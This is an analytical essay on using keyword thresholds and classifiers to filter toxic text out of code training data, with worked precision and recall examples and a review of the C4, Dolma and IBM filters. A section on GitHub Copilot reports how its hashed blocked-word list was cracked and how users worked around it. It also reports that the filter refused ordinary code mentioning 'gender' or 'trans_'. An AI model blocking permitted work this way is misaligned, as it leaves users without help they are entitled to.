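Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, found a similar rate using a different method. A small language model labelled 124,757 GitHub conversations, a second program picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, and two of the researchers checked those by hand. They counted 946 toxic conversations, or 0.76 per cent. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because Sarker and colleagues counted comments rather than whole conversations. Rahman and colleagues also chose popular projects with signs of active moderation, and these may be politer than most.

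The rates differed somewhat by programming language, from 1.06 per cent of conversations in Python projects to 0.58 per cent in TypeScript. With only 20 to 74 projects per language, Rahman and colleagues could not rule out chance (p = 0.061). A developer has little reason to expect a filter to affect one language much more than others because its programmers are ruder, though accidental matches could still cause such a difference.

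The kind of project matters more. Sarker and colleagues found that being a game project raised the odds of belonging to the most toxic group, where at least 1 per cent of comments were toxic, about sevenfold. They note that many game projects do not consider profanity offensive. Company sponsorship roughly halved the odds of belonging to that group. Toxicity also rose with a project's age and number of stars, which makes it more likely that Strehmel's starred comparison group contained swearwords. These figures describe discussions, so they do not prove that game code contains more swearing, but a filter that counts swearwords may well remove more game code than banking code.

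## How is the removal threshold set?

A developer who filters files by counting swearwords has to decide how many a file may contain. Mishra and colleagues based IBM's threshold on the distribution of the counts and on reading some of the files, but they did not publish the steps. Other developers have described their own thresholds in enough detail to reconstruct the general method, though IBM may have used a different one.

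### Reading the distribution

The developer counts the hits in each file and plots the number of files with each count. Most source code files have no hits, since the word list that Elazar and colleagues used matched only 1.85 per cent of the files in The Stack. Far fewer files have one or two hits, and there is probably a long tail of files with dozens or hundreds. The developer picks a few candidate thresholds from the plot, reads a sample of files on either side of each, and chooses the threshold above which most files seem worth removing.

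IBM Research's *Granite Foundation Models* (2024) describes a similar method for ordinary text. A classifier scored every sentence, and IBM chose its thresholds by studying the distribution of scores in each document. The paper does not publish those thresholds either.

Candidate thresholds often come from percentiles. The 90th percentile of the counts is the value that 90 per cent of files do not exceed. In *CulturaX*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used percentiles to clean a web corpus in 167 languages. For each language, they measured the share of flagged words in every document, along with eleven other properties. They tried cut-offs from the 75th to the 95th percentile and chose the 90th, which gave the best data in the languages they examined.

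This choice would not work for keyword counts from source code. If 98 per cent of files have no hits, the 90th and 95th percentiles are both zero. The filter would then delete every file that contains even one listed word, which is the rule C4 uses.

Removing a fixed share of documents works better with classifier scores than with swearword counts. *Apertus* (2025) removed the 5 per cent of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. Its classifier gave continuous scores, so it could rank documents finely. A developer who tried to remove 5 per cent of source files by counting swearwords would run out of files with hits after about 2 per cent and have to pick the rest from files with none. Percentiles can still help with code, but only above the 99th, or if the developer calculates them from files with hits alone.

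### A worked example

Precision and recall measure how well a threshold works. Precision is the share of removed files that contain what the developer wanted to remove. Recall is the share of all files with such content that the filter removes. If the filter removes TP of these files and misses FN of them, and also removes FP harmless files, then precision is TP / (TP + FP) and recall is TP / (TP + FN).

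The table shows an invented corpus of a million files. The third column counts files with hateful or abusive text. The last column adds files that contain only profanity, such as a curse about a bug. The remaining files with hits contain accidental matches.

| Hits in the file | Files | Hateful or abusive | Hateful, abusive or profane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 985,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 90 | 6,300 |
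| 2 to 4 | 4,000 | 120 | 3,200 |
| 5 to 9 | 1,200 | 120 | 1,080 |
| 10 or more | 800 | 200 | 680 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 630 | 12,260 |

Removing every file with at least one hit deletes 15,000 files, of which 530 are hateful or abusive. Precision is 530 / 15,000, or 3.5 per cent, and recall is 530 / 630, or 84 per cent. The next table gives the results for higher thresholds and for both definitions of the target.

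| Remove files with at least | Files removed | Precision, hate and abuse | Recall, hate and abuse | Precision, any profanity too | Recall, any profanity too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hit | 15,000 | 3.5% | 84% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 hits | 6,000 | 7.3% | 70% | 83% | 40% |
| 5 hits | 2,000 | 16% | 51% | 88% | 14% |
| 10 hits | 800 | 25% | 32% | 85% | 6% |

If the developer only wants to remove hate and abuse, most of the files removed at any threshold are harmless. Even at ten hits, three out of four removed files are harmless, and the filter misses two-thirds of the hateful or abusive ones. If the developer also wants to remove profanity, the filter looks precise at any threshold, but at a high threshold it misses nearly all the files it should remove, because most profane files contain only one or two swearwords. Precision also falls slightly at ten hits because of the example's assumption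 that accidental matches, from minified files and embedded data, make up a larger share there.

The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number. It is highest at a threshold of ten hits (0.28) when the target is hate and abuse, and at one hit (0.83) when profanity is included. The choice of threshold therefore depends more on what the filter is meant to remove than on the statistics. IBM's label covers profanity as well as hate and abuse.

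F1 also ignores how serious each kind of mistake is. If keeping a harmful file is h times as bad as losing a harmless one, removing a group of files is worthwhile when more than 1 / (1 + h) of them are harmful. For hate and abuse, the harmful share is 1 per cent among files with one hit, 3 per cent with two to four, 10 per cent with five to nine and 25 per cent with ten or more. If h is 20, the share has to exceed 4.8 per cent, so the developer should remove files with at least five hits. If h is 50, the share has to exceed 2 per cent, so the threshold drops to two hits.

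Reading a sample of files gives a decent estimate of precision. Among 200 files with five to nine hits, a reader should find about 20 hateful or abusive ones, give or take eight. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the filter missed. Only one in 9,850 files without hits is hateful or abusive, so a reader who checked 1,000 would have a 90 per cent chance of finding none. Manual inspection of the kind IBM mentions can show that a threshold removes too much, but inspectors can easily miss harmful files that remain.

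Checks on real text have also found low precision. *mOSCAR* (2024) built a web corpus and removed any document with at least two different words from a toxicity list. It reports that a manual check of 1,000 removed documents in English and 1,000 in French found 568 with toxic content. The paper doesn't make clear whether 568 is the total or the count for each language, so precision was either 28 or 57 per cent.

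In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students weighed the harm of keeping a passage against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of the web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, which suggests a precision of about 12 per cent. Precision on ordinary web text could be quite different, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, and all the sentences mentioned gender or origin.

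### Counts, densities and weights

A threshold based on a raw count is more likely to remove long files, which contain more matches even if offensive words are no more frequent in them. Long files also contain more code, so a filter that removes 0.2 per cent of files may remove a much larger share of the corpus.

Hit density corrects for length but penalizes short files, where a single word can raise the density from zero to far above average. Six hits in 5,000 lines is 1.2 per thousand lines, while one hit in a 20-line script is 50 per thousand. A limit of five hits would remove the long file and keep the script, and a limit of ten hits per thousand lines would do the reverse. A sensible compromise is to remove a file only if it meets both a minimum number of hits and a minimum density.

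The choice of denominator also affects which files are removed. A minified program may be one very long line, so a few accidental matches would give it a very high density per line. Dividing by tokens or characters is safer, although a large table of numbers can still lower the measured density of a file with abusive comments.

Thresholds for ordinary text are commonly based on the proportion of flagged content. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), which covers another multilingual corpus, describes a filter based on the ratio of flagged words. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024), which presents IBM's classifier, suggests discarding documents in which a large percentage of sentences score highly.

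Code adds a further complication because programmers reuse names. If a program refers to `crapBuffer` forty times, a filter that looks inside identifiers counts forty hits, even though the programmer chose the name once. *mOSCAR* avoids this by counting distinct words, so the forty uses would count once. But a slur repeated forty times would also count only once, so a developer might prefer to count each identifier once and every occurrence of a word in the comments.

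All of these rules treat a slur the same as a mild curse. A developer can distinguish them by giving each word a weight and adding up the weights of the hits. *Raply* (2024), which describes a rap generator, used severity ratings from 1 to 3 that five annotators had assigned to a list of obscenities. For each line of a song, it added up the ratings and divided the total by the number of tokens.

A scale of 1 to 3 is too narrow to fix the problem in code, because ten mild curses about a bug would still score 10 and one slur would score 3. The slur would need a weight above 10 to outrank them, and a file with more curses could still score higher. Two separate limits would be simpler, a very low one for slurs and a high one for expletives.

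### One threshold or one for each programming language

Mishra and colleagues refer to "the HAP threshold", which suggests a single value for all 116 programming languages. There are reasons to vary it by language, since typical file lengths and the number of comments differ, and a harmless abbreviation may be common in one language and rare in another.

Nguyen and colleagues report that native speakers set the filter limits for the multilingual text corpus ROOTS by hand in 13 languages, using samples of a few thousand documents. Some of those limits lay almost outside the range of values in the full data, so the filters had very little effect. Small samples would be even less useful for code. In the invented corpus above, a sample of 3,000 files would contain about six with five or more hits.

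*FineWeb2* (2025) tested automatic ways of adapting English thresholds to other languages by training 207 small models on the filtered text. Removing the worst 10 per cent worked best for one group of rules, removing the same share as in English worked best for another, and setting the limit at the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English worked best for a third. These rules dealt with repetition and poor-quality text, so the results only show that automatic adaptation is worth testing for hateful or profane content. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found that setting thresholds for each language brought little gain over removing duplicates and text in the wrong script.

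Removing the same share of files in every programming language assumes that each has the same share of harmful files. Rahman and colleagues found no clear difference between languages in GitHub conversations, which gives this assumption some support. If a language's standard functions contain listed words, the fixed share limits how many of its files are removed, but those files could be mostly harmless. It would be better to correct the dictionary for that language first. For rare languages, a shared threshold is probably more reliable, because a separate one would depend on a handful of files.

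### Two cut-offs in Dolma

*Dolma* trained one classifier to detect hate and another to detect obscene content, and removed sentences from web pages when a score exceeded a threshold. To choose a threshold, it compared a loose one of 0.4 with a strict one of 0.0004. The loose threshold removed 5.5 to 7.3 per cent of the text, and the strict one removed 29.1 to 34.9 per cent.

They chose these values after looking at the distribution of scores, which had one peak near 0 and another near 1. Because the peaks are so far apart, any cut-off between about 0.1 and 0.9 should give similar results. The strict cut-off lies inside the lower peak, so it also removes sentences that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless.

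Models with 1.2 billion parameters did better on general language tests after training on the strictly filtered text. Dolma's makers still chose the loose cut-off because they needed the text to reach their target size. Their filters had removed more text in total than expected because each caught largely different passages. The makers planned to start with more web pages next time and filter them more strictly.

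The 0.4 threshold therefore reflects a shortage of data, so another developer has little reason to copy it. It is also no guide to filtering code. For the dataset's 411 billion tokens of code, the Dolma paper describes masking personal data and removing files that contained passwords or other secrets, but no toxicity filter.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tried three thresholds, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, on toxicity scores from Perspective API, an automatic scoring service. The paper describes these thresholds as relatively low. Training a model on the data filtered at each threshold is expensive, but it lets a developer choose a threshold by its effect on the model as well as by inspecting the removed files.

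### Checking the flagged files again

A developer can also use the word count only to decide which files to examine more closely. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this to remove biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers, and the final list had 6,178 terms. Documents with two or more of these terms ("more than two" in one sentence of the paper) went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove them.

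The word search cleared 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents, so the slower classifier would have to check only the remaining 8.42 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that creating and running the whole system would add 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training. They set the classifier's cut-off at 0.0105, low enough to remove even documents it scored as probably harmless. In the data for the final stage of training, the word search flagged 9.36 per cent of documents, and the classifier also flagged about half of those, or 4.96 per cent of the total.

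They also trained models on data from which they had removed every flagged document without a second check. Those models averaged 29.9 per cent on questions about dangerous biology, compared with 30.5 per cent when the classifier checked all flagged documents and 39.7 per cent with no filtering. Average scores on general tests, in the same order, were 55.5, 57.4 and 56.1 per cent. The second check apparently saved some useful text while barely weakening the filter, though differences of a point or two could be chance.

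The word search had 98 per cent recall on test documents and 44 or 58 per cent precision, depending on the test set. More than a third of the test documents were targets, so precision would probably be lower in an ordinary corpus, where targets are rarer. Recall would also be lower for hate and abuse, because a programmer can demean someone without using any listed word, whereas papers on virology can hardly avoid technical terms.

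O'Brien and colleagues also tested each term, keeping it only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in their labelled collection were in the dangerous papers. A similar test on source code would remove "cum" from the dictionary if, as seems likely, it nearly always stands for "cumulative" there.

Suppose that a classifier checks all 15,000 files in the invented corpus with at least one hit. If it correctly flags 90 per cent of the hateful or abusive ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, the filter removes about 1,200 files, with a precision of 40 per cent and a recall of 76 per cent. Both figures are much better than those for a simple limit of five hits. However, recall cannot exceed 84 per cent, because the classifier never checks the 100 harmful files without hits. The classifier may also make more mistakes on code than this example assumes.

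*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing data for later stages of training, uses two cut-offs. It accepts text with a toxicity score below 0.1, rejects text above 0.5, and can send text in between to a language model to be checked. This saves money when the extreme scores are reliable. Word counts in code may not be reliable enough for automatic rejection, since three-quarters of the files with ten or more hits in the example contain no hate or abuse.

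### Deleting the file, the comment or the word

The harm from a false match also depends on how much the developer deletes. If a filter replaced one word in a comment, the harm would be small, and the threshold could be much lower.

The options differ in how they affect a working program. This matters even though nobody runs the files during pretraining, because a model that learns from broken code may write broken code.

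| Method | Effect on the program | What the corpus loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | Other files that depend on it may stop working | All the code in the file |
| Delete the comment | Usually none | The explanation, if there was one |
| Mask the word | None in most comments, but often an error in an identifier | One word |
| Rewrite the text | None if the tool changes only comments or renames identifiers consistently | The original wording |
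| Leave the word but do not train on it | None | Nothing |

Deleting the whole file is the easiest method because the developer does not need to understand the programming language. *Raply* similarly removed whole songs because cutting individual lines could spoil their structure. Code has the same problem, since deleting a line that defines a variable breaks every later line that uses it.

Comments are safer to delete, but the developer needs a parser for each language to find them reliably. A `#` starts a comment in Python and an instruction to the compiler in C, and `//` may be part of a web address inside a string. Some comments contain instructions for other tools. Deleting a Python docstring causes a syntax error if the function contains nothing else. Deleting comments also leaves any offensive identifiers and strings in place.

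Masking works on identifiers only if the replacement is a valid name. A placeholder in angle brackets would turn `crapBuffer` into a syntax error in most languages. The replacement must also be the same everywhere the program uses the name, including in other files, and must not clash with an existing name. Masking a string can change what the program displays or cause a test to fail.

IBM's treatment of personal data shows a way around part of this problem. Mishra and colleagues replaced each IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network, with an artificial one in the right format instead of a placeholder, so a program can still read it. *Dolma* masks personal details in documents with up to five of them and removes documents with six or more. A developer could treat swearwords the same way, masking occasional ones in comments and deleting only the files with many.

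Rewriting would preserve more information. A language model could replace the comment in the Quake routine with a more useful note saying that the constant's origin is unexplained. The developer could check that the model had not altered the program by stripping the comments from both versions and comparing the remaining code. Renaming identifiers would require a tool that tracks where each name applies, and ideally a run of the project's tests. Rewriting millions of files would take a lot of compute, and the new comments might be wrong.

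Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested loss masking, which leaves the program's text intact. The model reads a flagged token as context for what follows, but training ignores its prediction of that token, so the model is not directly trained to write the swearword. The developer does this by multiplying the penalty −log p by zero for flagged tokens and by one for all others.

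Rathi and Radford also tried replacing the flagged tokens with a special marker, which hides them from the model completely but interrupts the surrounding text. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology. They trained models with 521 million parameters, filtering between 3 and 50 per cent of the tokens. Filtering tokens worsened the models' predictions of medical text as much as deleting documents did, but worsened their predictions of biology text less.

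In the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens set medical learning back so far that a model trained on unfiltered data could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. To match a model trained with whole documents deleted, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing power. Medical knowledge is spread across many words, unlike an expletive in a comment, so these figures do not predict the effect on swearing. But replacing tokens suits code well, because the model can learn from the rest of a file without learning to write the word its developer wants to avoid.

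## What harmless code does the filter remove?

Even a filter that matches the listed words perfectly will remove some inoffensive files, because programmers use many of those words as technical terms, names and data. Software that blocks insults, for example, has to specify which words to block. How much harmless code is lost depends on which words are in the dictionary and how often a file repeats them.

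### Technical terms and names

On Unix-like operating systems, the command `kill` stops a running program, and C's standard library function `abort` makes a program stop itself. Engineers have long called a device that controls others the "master" and the devices it controls "slaves". A list of swearwords would probably omit all of these terms, but a list meant to catch hate might include some. When Stranisci and Hardmeier searched web pages with a version of Hatebase, a lexicon of hate speech, "slave" and "married to" were among the five most frequent matches.

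Tan, Rahman and Tan (2026), in *From Codebases to LLMs*, counted terms that an industry group, the Inclusive Naming Initiative, wants programmers to replace or use with care. In 461 repositories from Linux Foundation projects, they found "abort" 24,354 times across 296 repositories and the master–slave pair 7,098 times across 97, averaging 82 and 73 uses per repository where the terms occur. A filter dictionary that included "slave" would not affect most projects but would heavily affect a minority, especially those that copy data between databases.

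The effect would also vary by programming language. "Abort" made up 73 per cent of the flagged identifiers in JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 71 per cent in Rust projects, mostly because both groups take the word from standard tools such as JavaScript's `AbortController`. In Java projects the master–slave pair made up 27 per cent, compared with 4 per cent or less elsewhere. Programmers have to call a library's function by the name its makers gave it, so these hits are not evidence of rudeness.

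Some programmers object to the term "slave". Tayeb and Alahmadi (2026), in *The Perception and Impact of Non-inclusive Language in Software Artifacts*, surveyed 1,212 open-source contributors about this and similar terms. On average, the contributors reported little harm at work, but women, non-binary people and US residents were more likely to consider the terms non-inclusive. More than half of those who considered them non-inclusive felt that the terms damaged their sense of inclusion and the diversity of their teams. These objections are a reason to rename a variable, as the Python, Django and Drupal projects did, but a weak reason to delete a working device driver from the training data.

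A toxicity classifier may handle technical terms no better than a word list. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (Sarker, Turzo and Bosu, 2020) tested five detectors on 6,533 code-review comments. When Perspective API flagged a comment as toxic, it was correct 76 per cent of the time for general online comments, but only 40 per cent of the time for code-review comments. The detectors often misread "dead" code (code that never runs), "dirty" memory (memory that a program has changed) and "naked" pointers in C++. They also flagged self-deprecating comments, such as one that began "Maybe a stupid question".

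Exempting these words would let abusive comments through. The same researchers found "kill" in a comment telling a colleague to kill himself, and "garbage" in a dismissal of someone's work. Retraining detectors on comments by software engineers worked better. It raised one detector's F1 score on code reviews from 0.41 to 0.88, though the test comments came from the same projects as the training comments.

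Names can also trigger the filter in harmless code. Brainfuck is a programming language, and programmers enjoy writing interpreters for it in other languages. A filter that splits identifiers into words counts a match every time a name like `BrainFuckParser` appears.

People's names are less of a problem. In the web text that Stranisci and Hardmeier studied, "dick" was among the most frequent matches for the word list used to filter C4. They searched only sentences that named a person, so many of these matches were probably the name Dick. In source code, an author's name usually appears once, in the copyright notice, so only a threshold at or near zero would remove the file because of it.

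### Form fields, medicine and law

"Sex" is on C4's word list and is also a column name in many databases. A standard exercise for beginners in machine learning is to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic, using a table with columns for age, ticket class and sex. A typical solution refers to the sex column several times, to count the survivors, convert the values to numbers and draw a chart. A filter with "sex" in its dictionary and a threshold of five could remove many of these solutions.

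Medical software can produce far more hits. A program that assigns codes to hospital diagnoses may contain a table with a line for every disease of the genitals and bowel, and another for injuries from sexual assault. Software for courts or the police needs the names of sexual offences. Both kinds of software repeat words on the filter's list because, as on a pornographic page, those words name the subject. A high threshold therefore does not protect them.

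A developer can avoid much of this by choosing the dictionary carefully. IBM's filter targets hateful, abusive and profane content, and neither "sex" as a column heading nor the medical name of an organ is any of these. But the public lists that a developer might start with contain many sexual terms, because they were often meant to filter pornography. Nobody outside IBM can check whether its dictionary includes such terms.

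### Code that fights abuse

A count threshold is most likely to remove software that detects abuse. If a programmer writes a chat filter with 300 banned words in a Python list, the file has at least 300 hits, while most files with any swearing probably have one or two. The tests may contain hundreds more, to check that the filter catches each insult and its variant spellings. Any threshold low enough to remove a file with fifty swear words in its comments will also remove the word list.

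Refinements to a simple keyword count don't stop the filter from removing a banned-word list. Measuring hits relative to file length makes removal more likely, because nearly every word in the list is a hit. Counting distinct words doesn't help either, because the list contains more distinct offensive words than almost any other file. Giving slurs extra weight raises its score further. Manual inspection may not catch the mistake, because a developer who opens the file sees a page of slurs and could easily conclude that the filter works.

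The same applies to tools that encourage politer code, because they have to contain the terms they search for. Tan and colleagues mention two such programs, woke and blocklint, which search a project for terms such as "slave" and "blacklist" so that programmers can replace them.

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who shouts an insult uses it, and someone who writes "this word is an insult" mentions it. A word count ignores the difference, and classifiers often get it wrong. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on experts' replies to hateful statements, which argued against the statements and often repeated some of their words. Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly marked 20 per cent of the replies as hateful, and GPT-4 wrongly marked 9 per cent.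 Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the language models' errors, and current models would probably do better. A bare list of slurs may be harder to classify than these replies because it contains no argument to show whether its author opposes hateful speech.

A model trained without these files has fewer examples of which words moderators block, how they catch disguised spellings, and how they avoid blocking innocent words. It also has fewer examples of tests for such software. A programmer who asks it for a chat filter might get a plausible program with a poor word list and no useful tests.

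However, much moderation code would survive IBM's procedure because programmers often keep the word list in a separate file. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) describes a function named `remove_profanity` in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on the language model GPT-2. The function passes the game's output to a separate module, which replaces any of 114 listed words with asterisks. The file with the function need not contain any swearwords, so a model trained on the filtered code can still learn how the program is structured.

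The length rule removes some word lists before they reach the HAP filter. A JSON list of a thousand words, for example, would take up about 10,000 characters, twice IBM's limit for such files. The HAP filter mainly affects lists and tests that programmers wrote directly into source files.

A simple word filter may also keep detectors made of search patterns, and is more likely to keep the more sophisticated ones. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) publishes the patterns it used to find abuse of chatbots, including 16 for profanity. One is `\bcrap(py|s)?\b`, which matches "crap", "crappy" and "craps". A whole-word search for "crap" misses the pattern itself because the `b` of the boundary marker `\b` touches the `c`. Splitting the pattern into words doesn't help, since it produces "bcrap". Other patterns put a plus sign after each letter to catch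 repeated letters, so even a substring search misses them.

### What C4's word list removed

The best evidence that filters remove harmless material comes from web text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Jesse Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its word list. The list removed about 8 per cent of documents, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but 21 per cent of tokens, or 42 billion of 198 billion. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and remaining ones about 430, as one would expect if longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

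"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" sorted a random sample of 100,000 documents that a keyword blocklist had removed from the C4 web corpus into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist was originally made to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, so it may include words that are normal in an article.

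Dodge and colleagues then tested how strongly mentions of different groups of people were associated with a page's removal. They used pointwise mutual information, log [p(x, r) / (p(x) p(r))], where p(x) is the probability that a page mentions identity x, p(r) is the probability that the list removes a page, and p(x, r) is the probability of both. It is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had higher scores than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of the removed pages and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

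The word list also removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model had assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The model was trained on tweets and US census data, so it may have assigned some pages to a minority dialect only because they were informal or explicit. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of a sevenfold difference.

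Stranisci and Hardmeier later applied the same list to sentences that mentioned identifiable people in samples of Common Crawl from August 2024. It removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. For people from post-colonial countries and minorities, the figures were 3 per cent for women and 1.6 per cent for men. Pornography explains some of this, because "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The Hatebase lexicon removed much less, but it also removed more mentions of women than of men within each group.

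These percentages do not apply to source code. A filter like IBM's allows some flagged words in a file, whereas C4's filter removed a page for containing one. Most comments in code are also too short and technical to show much dialect, and Elazar and colleagues found that words for gender, race and religion in The Stack mostly appeared outside natural language. There seems to be no comparable audit of a filtered code corpus.

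Identity terms could still lead the filter to remove harmless code wherever software describes people. If a health survey lists sexual orientations, the same words appear in the form, the code that checks the answers and the tests. They appear again in localisation files, which hold a program's text in a particular language. These files can also contain matches unrelated to identity. "Slut" is Swedish for "end", "fart" is Danish for "speed" and "dick" is German for "thick", so an English keyword list can match several words in a translated video player.

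Filters can also remove harmless documentation. Tan and colleagues found that 29 per cent of the flagged terms in the Linux Foundation repositories were in documentation and 32 per cent were in identifiers. Many projects publish a code of conduct that forbids harassment on grounds such as sex or sexual orientation, and C4's rule would delete it for containing the single word "sex". A filter with a higher threshold would normally keep a code of conduct, but might remove a moderator's guide that gives examples of each kind of abuse.

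### Copilot's blocked words

GitHub Copilot used a list of 1,170 words to block prompts and suggestions, and this is the best-documented case of a word list applied to code. Although the list did not filter training files, it shows which harmless words such a list catches in real programs.

GitHub stored each word in Copilot as a hash, a number computed from the word's letters, rather than in readable form. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published the plug-in he wrote to recover the words with John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The program computes the hash of each candidate word and checks whether it is on the list.

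The hash function starts with h = 352,960,512. For each character, it replaces h with (33h) XOR c, where c is the character's numerical code and XOR compares two binary numbers, giving a 1 wherever their digits differ. It keeps only the last 32 binary digits of the result. The hash is very fast to compute, which makes guessing easy.

Guessing strings and checking them against the hashes also produces false matches, because each hash is a 32-digit binary number with only about 4.3 billion possible values. A random string has about one chance in 3.7 million of matching one of the 1,170 hashes. Trying a million English words would produce fewer than one accidental match on average, but trying every combination of eight letters would produce about 57,000. Recovering the unusual entries therefore required some judgement about which matches were plausible.

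One of the plug-in's test strings is `qrsqrt`, the name of the Quake III Arena routine without its underscore. The other test strings include "password" and "copilot", so the presence of `qrsqrt` does not prove that GitHub had blocked the routine.

The recovered list included political terms as well as offensive ones, and Dolan-Gavitt, quoted in an NYU summary of press coverage, called it "not a very sophisticated approach". In plain text, the list would produce at least a thousand hits in a training filter, enough to exceed any threshold, but it produces none because the words are stored as hashes. A developer who wanted to keep moderation code in future training sets could store word lists this way, although a model would learn little about the words from them.

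Users later reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in files that contained "gender" or "sex". One user, in *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. The user complained that Copilot shut down on most files in projects where gender came up often. Another suggested putting `x_` in front of a name that caused the problem.

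The opening post of *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*, a discussion on the forum network Lemmy, reports that Copilot also refused to help with names beginning `trans_`, a common abbreviation for "transaction". If so, Copilot was probably splitting identifiers at underscores and checking each piece, in which case `x_gender` would not have helped. One participant found that Copilot would not work on his script for detecting slurs on Lemmy until he removed the list of slurs from the file. A training filter would probably delete that file for the same reason.

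Not everyone in the discussion could reproduce the problem. One participant asked Copilot for a script to sort contacts by gender and got one. Another reported that the chat window and the automatic suggestions behaved differently, and that the suggestions still failed on a script involving gender. These are anecdotes about a product that changed often, but the reports about automatic suggestions are consistent.

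GitHub now describes the safeguard in more general terms. Microsoft's training material, quoted in *Github copilot outbound flow clarification* (Wang, 2024), refers to a "toxicity filter" that removes harmful or offensive output. GitHub's *Application card*, as of July 2026, describes content filters that scan both prompts and responses. It lists tests for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but mentions no word list and does not explain how the filters detect offensive content. It also warns that if a proposed change contains offensive terms, Copilot's suggested description may repeat them. This suggests a less absolute rule than in 2021, at least for that feature, but GitHub does not say whether it still blocks any of the 1,170 words.

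### Does a small loss matter?

One defence of a training filter is that it removes too little to harm a model's general ability to write code. Even when one match was enough to flag a file, the search flagged less than 2 per cent of The Stack. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8 per cent of their documents by word search alone, and their models' average score on general tests fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Their documents were ordinary text, not code, but there is no obvious reason why removing a smaller share of code files would do more damage.

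The filter can remove the files that use a common technical term most often and still leave plenty of examples. "Abort" appears in nearly two-thirds of the Linux Foundation repositories, so the training data would still contain the function thousands of times. The same goes for `kill` and for forms with a field for sex. Losing a few hundred Titanic dataset tutorials would do no harm.

A filter that removes little of a corpus overall can still remove a large share of its material on one subject or from one group. C4's figures imply that its word list removed about 185,000 documents in African American English, which made up only 0.05 per cent of the corpus but 42 per cent of the documents in that dialect. A code filter might similarly remove most of the moderation files that contain realistic word lists and tests without visibly changing results on a general coding benchmark.

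Other sources, such as web pages about moderation or files in which the programmer disguised the words, may make up for some of this loss. But earlier research cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier found that removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, so these sources may not be enough.

The harmless files most at risk of removal are easy to find because they have the highest keyword counts. A developer could take the files with more than, say, a hundred matches and have a language model separate word lists, tests and medical tables from genuine abuse. In a corpus of hundreds of millions of files, this might mean checking tens of thousands, which is far less work than training the model.

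## What harmful text does the filter leave in?

Checking the files with the most hits can keep harmless code from being removed, but it misses harmful files with few hits or none. A word filter leaves those files in because they contain too few listed words, because the dictionary does not cover their spelling, phrasing or language, or because the harm comes from what the program does.

### Lone insults and disguised words

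If a thousand-line file contains one comment with a slur against a nationality, the file has only one hit, and any filter that allows at least one hit keeps it. In the invented corpus used earlier to compare thresholds, 210 of the 630 hateful or abusive files have between one and four hits, and a filter that removes files with at least five hits keeps all 210. The separate limit for slurs suggested earlier would catch the slur but not "whoever wrote this is an idiot", because few developers would delete a whole file for a single "idiot".

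Programmers also disguise swearwords, as in `cr4p` or "sh*t". Splitting identifiers into words makes this worse by turning `cr4p` into "cr" and "p". Zhuo, Yang and Peng (2025) point out in *Combating Toxic Language*, a review of research on software engineers' language, that whoever writes the search patterns has to anticipate each substitution.

A developer could convert look-alike digits back into letters before searching, but code contains many digits that stand for numbers. If 5 becomes "s", a substring search finds "ass" in 0xAA55, the number that marks a disk as bootable. Abbreviations can also cause false matches. "WTF" is usually an expletive, but Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023), in *ToxiSpanSE*, found a comment in which it was the name of a software library.

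### Hostility without a listed word

A keyword filter can leave in condescending text because every word in it may be polite. *ToxiShield* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GitHub pull requests: "Please try to understand the code you're commenting on". A source file might contain a note such as "left this here for the geniuses in the database team".

Remarks like these make up a substantial part of the hostility between programmers. In the sample of 532 toxic pull-request comments described earlier, 42 per cent contained no profanity. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) puts milder offensive comments from developer communities in a separate category, and none of them contains a swearword or a racial term.

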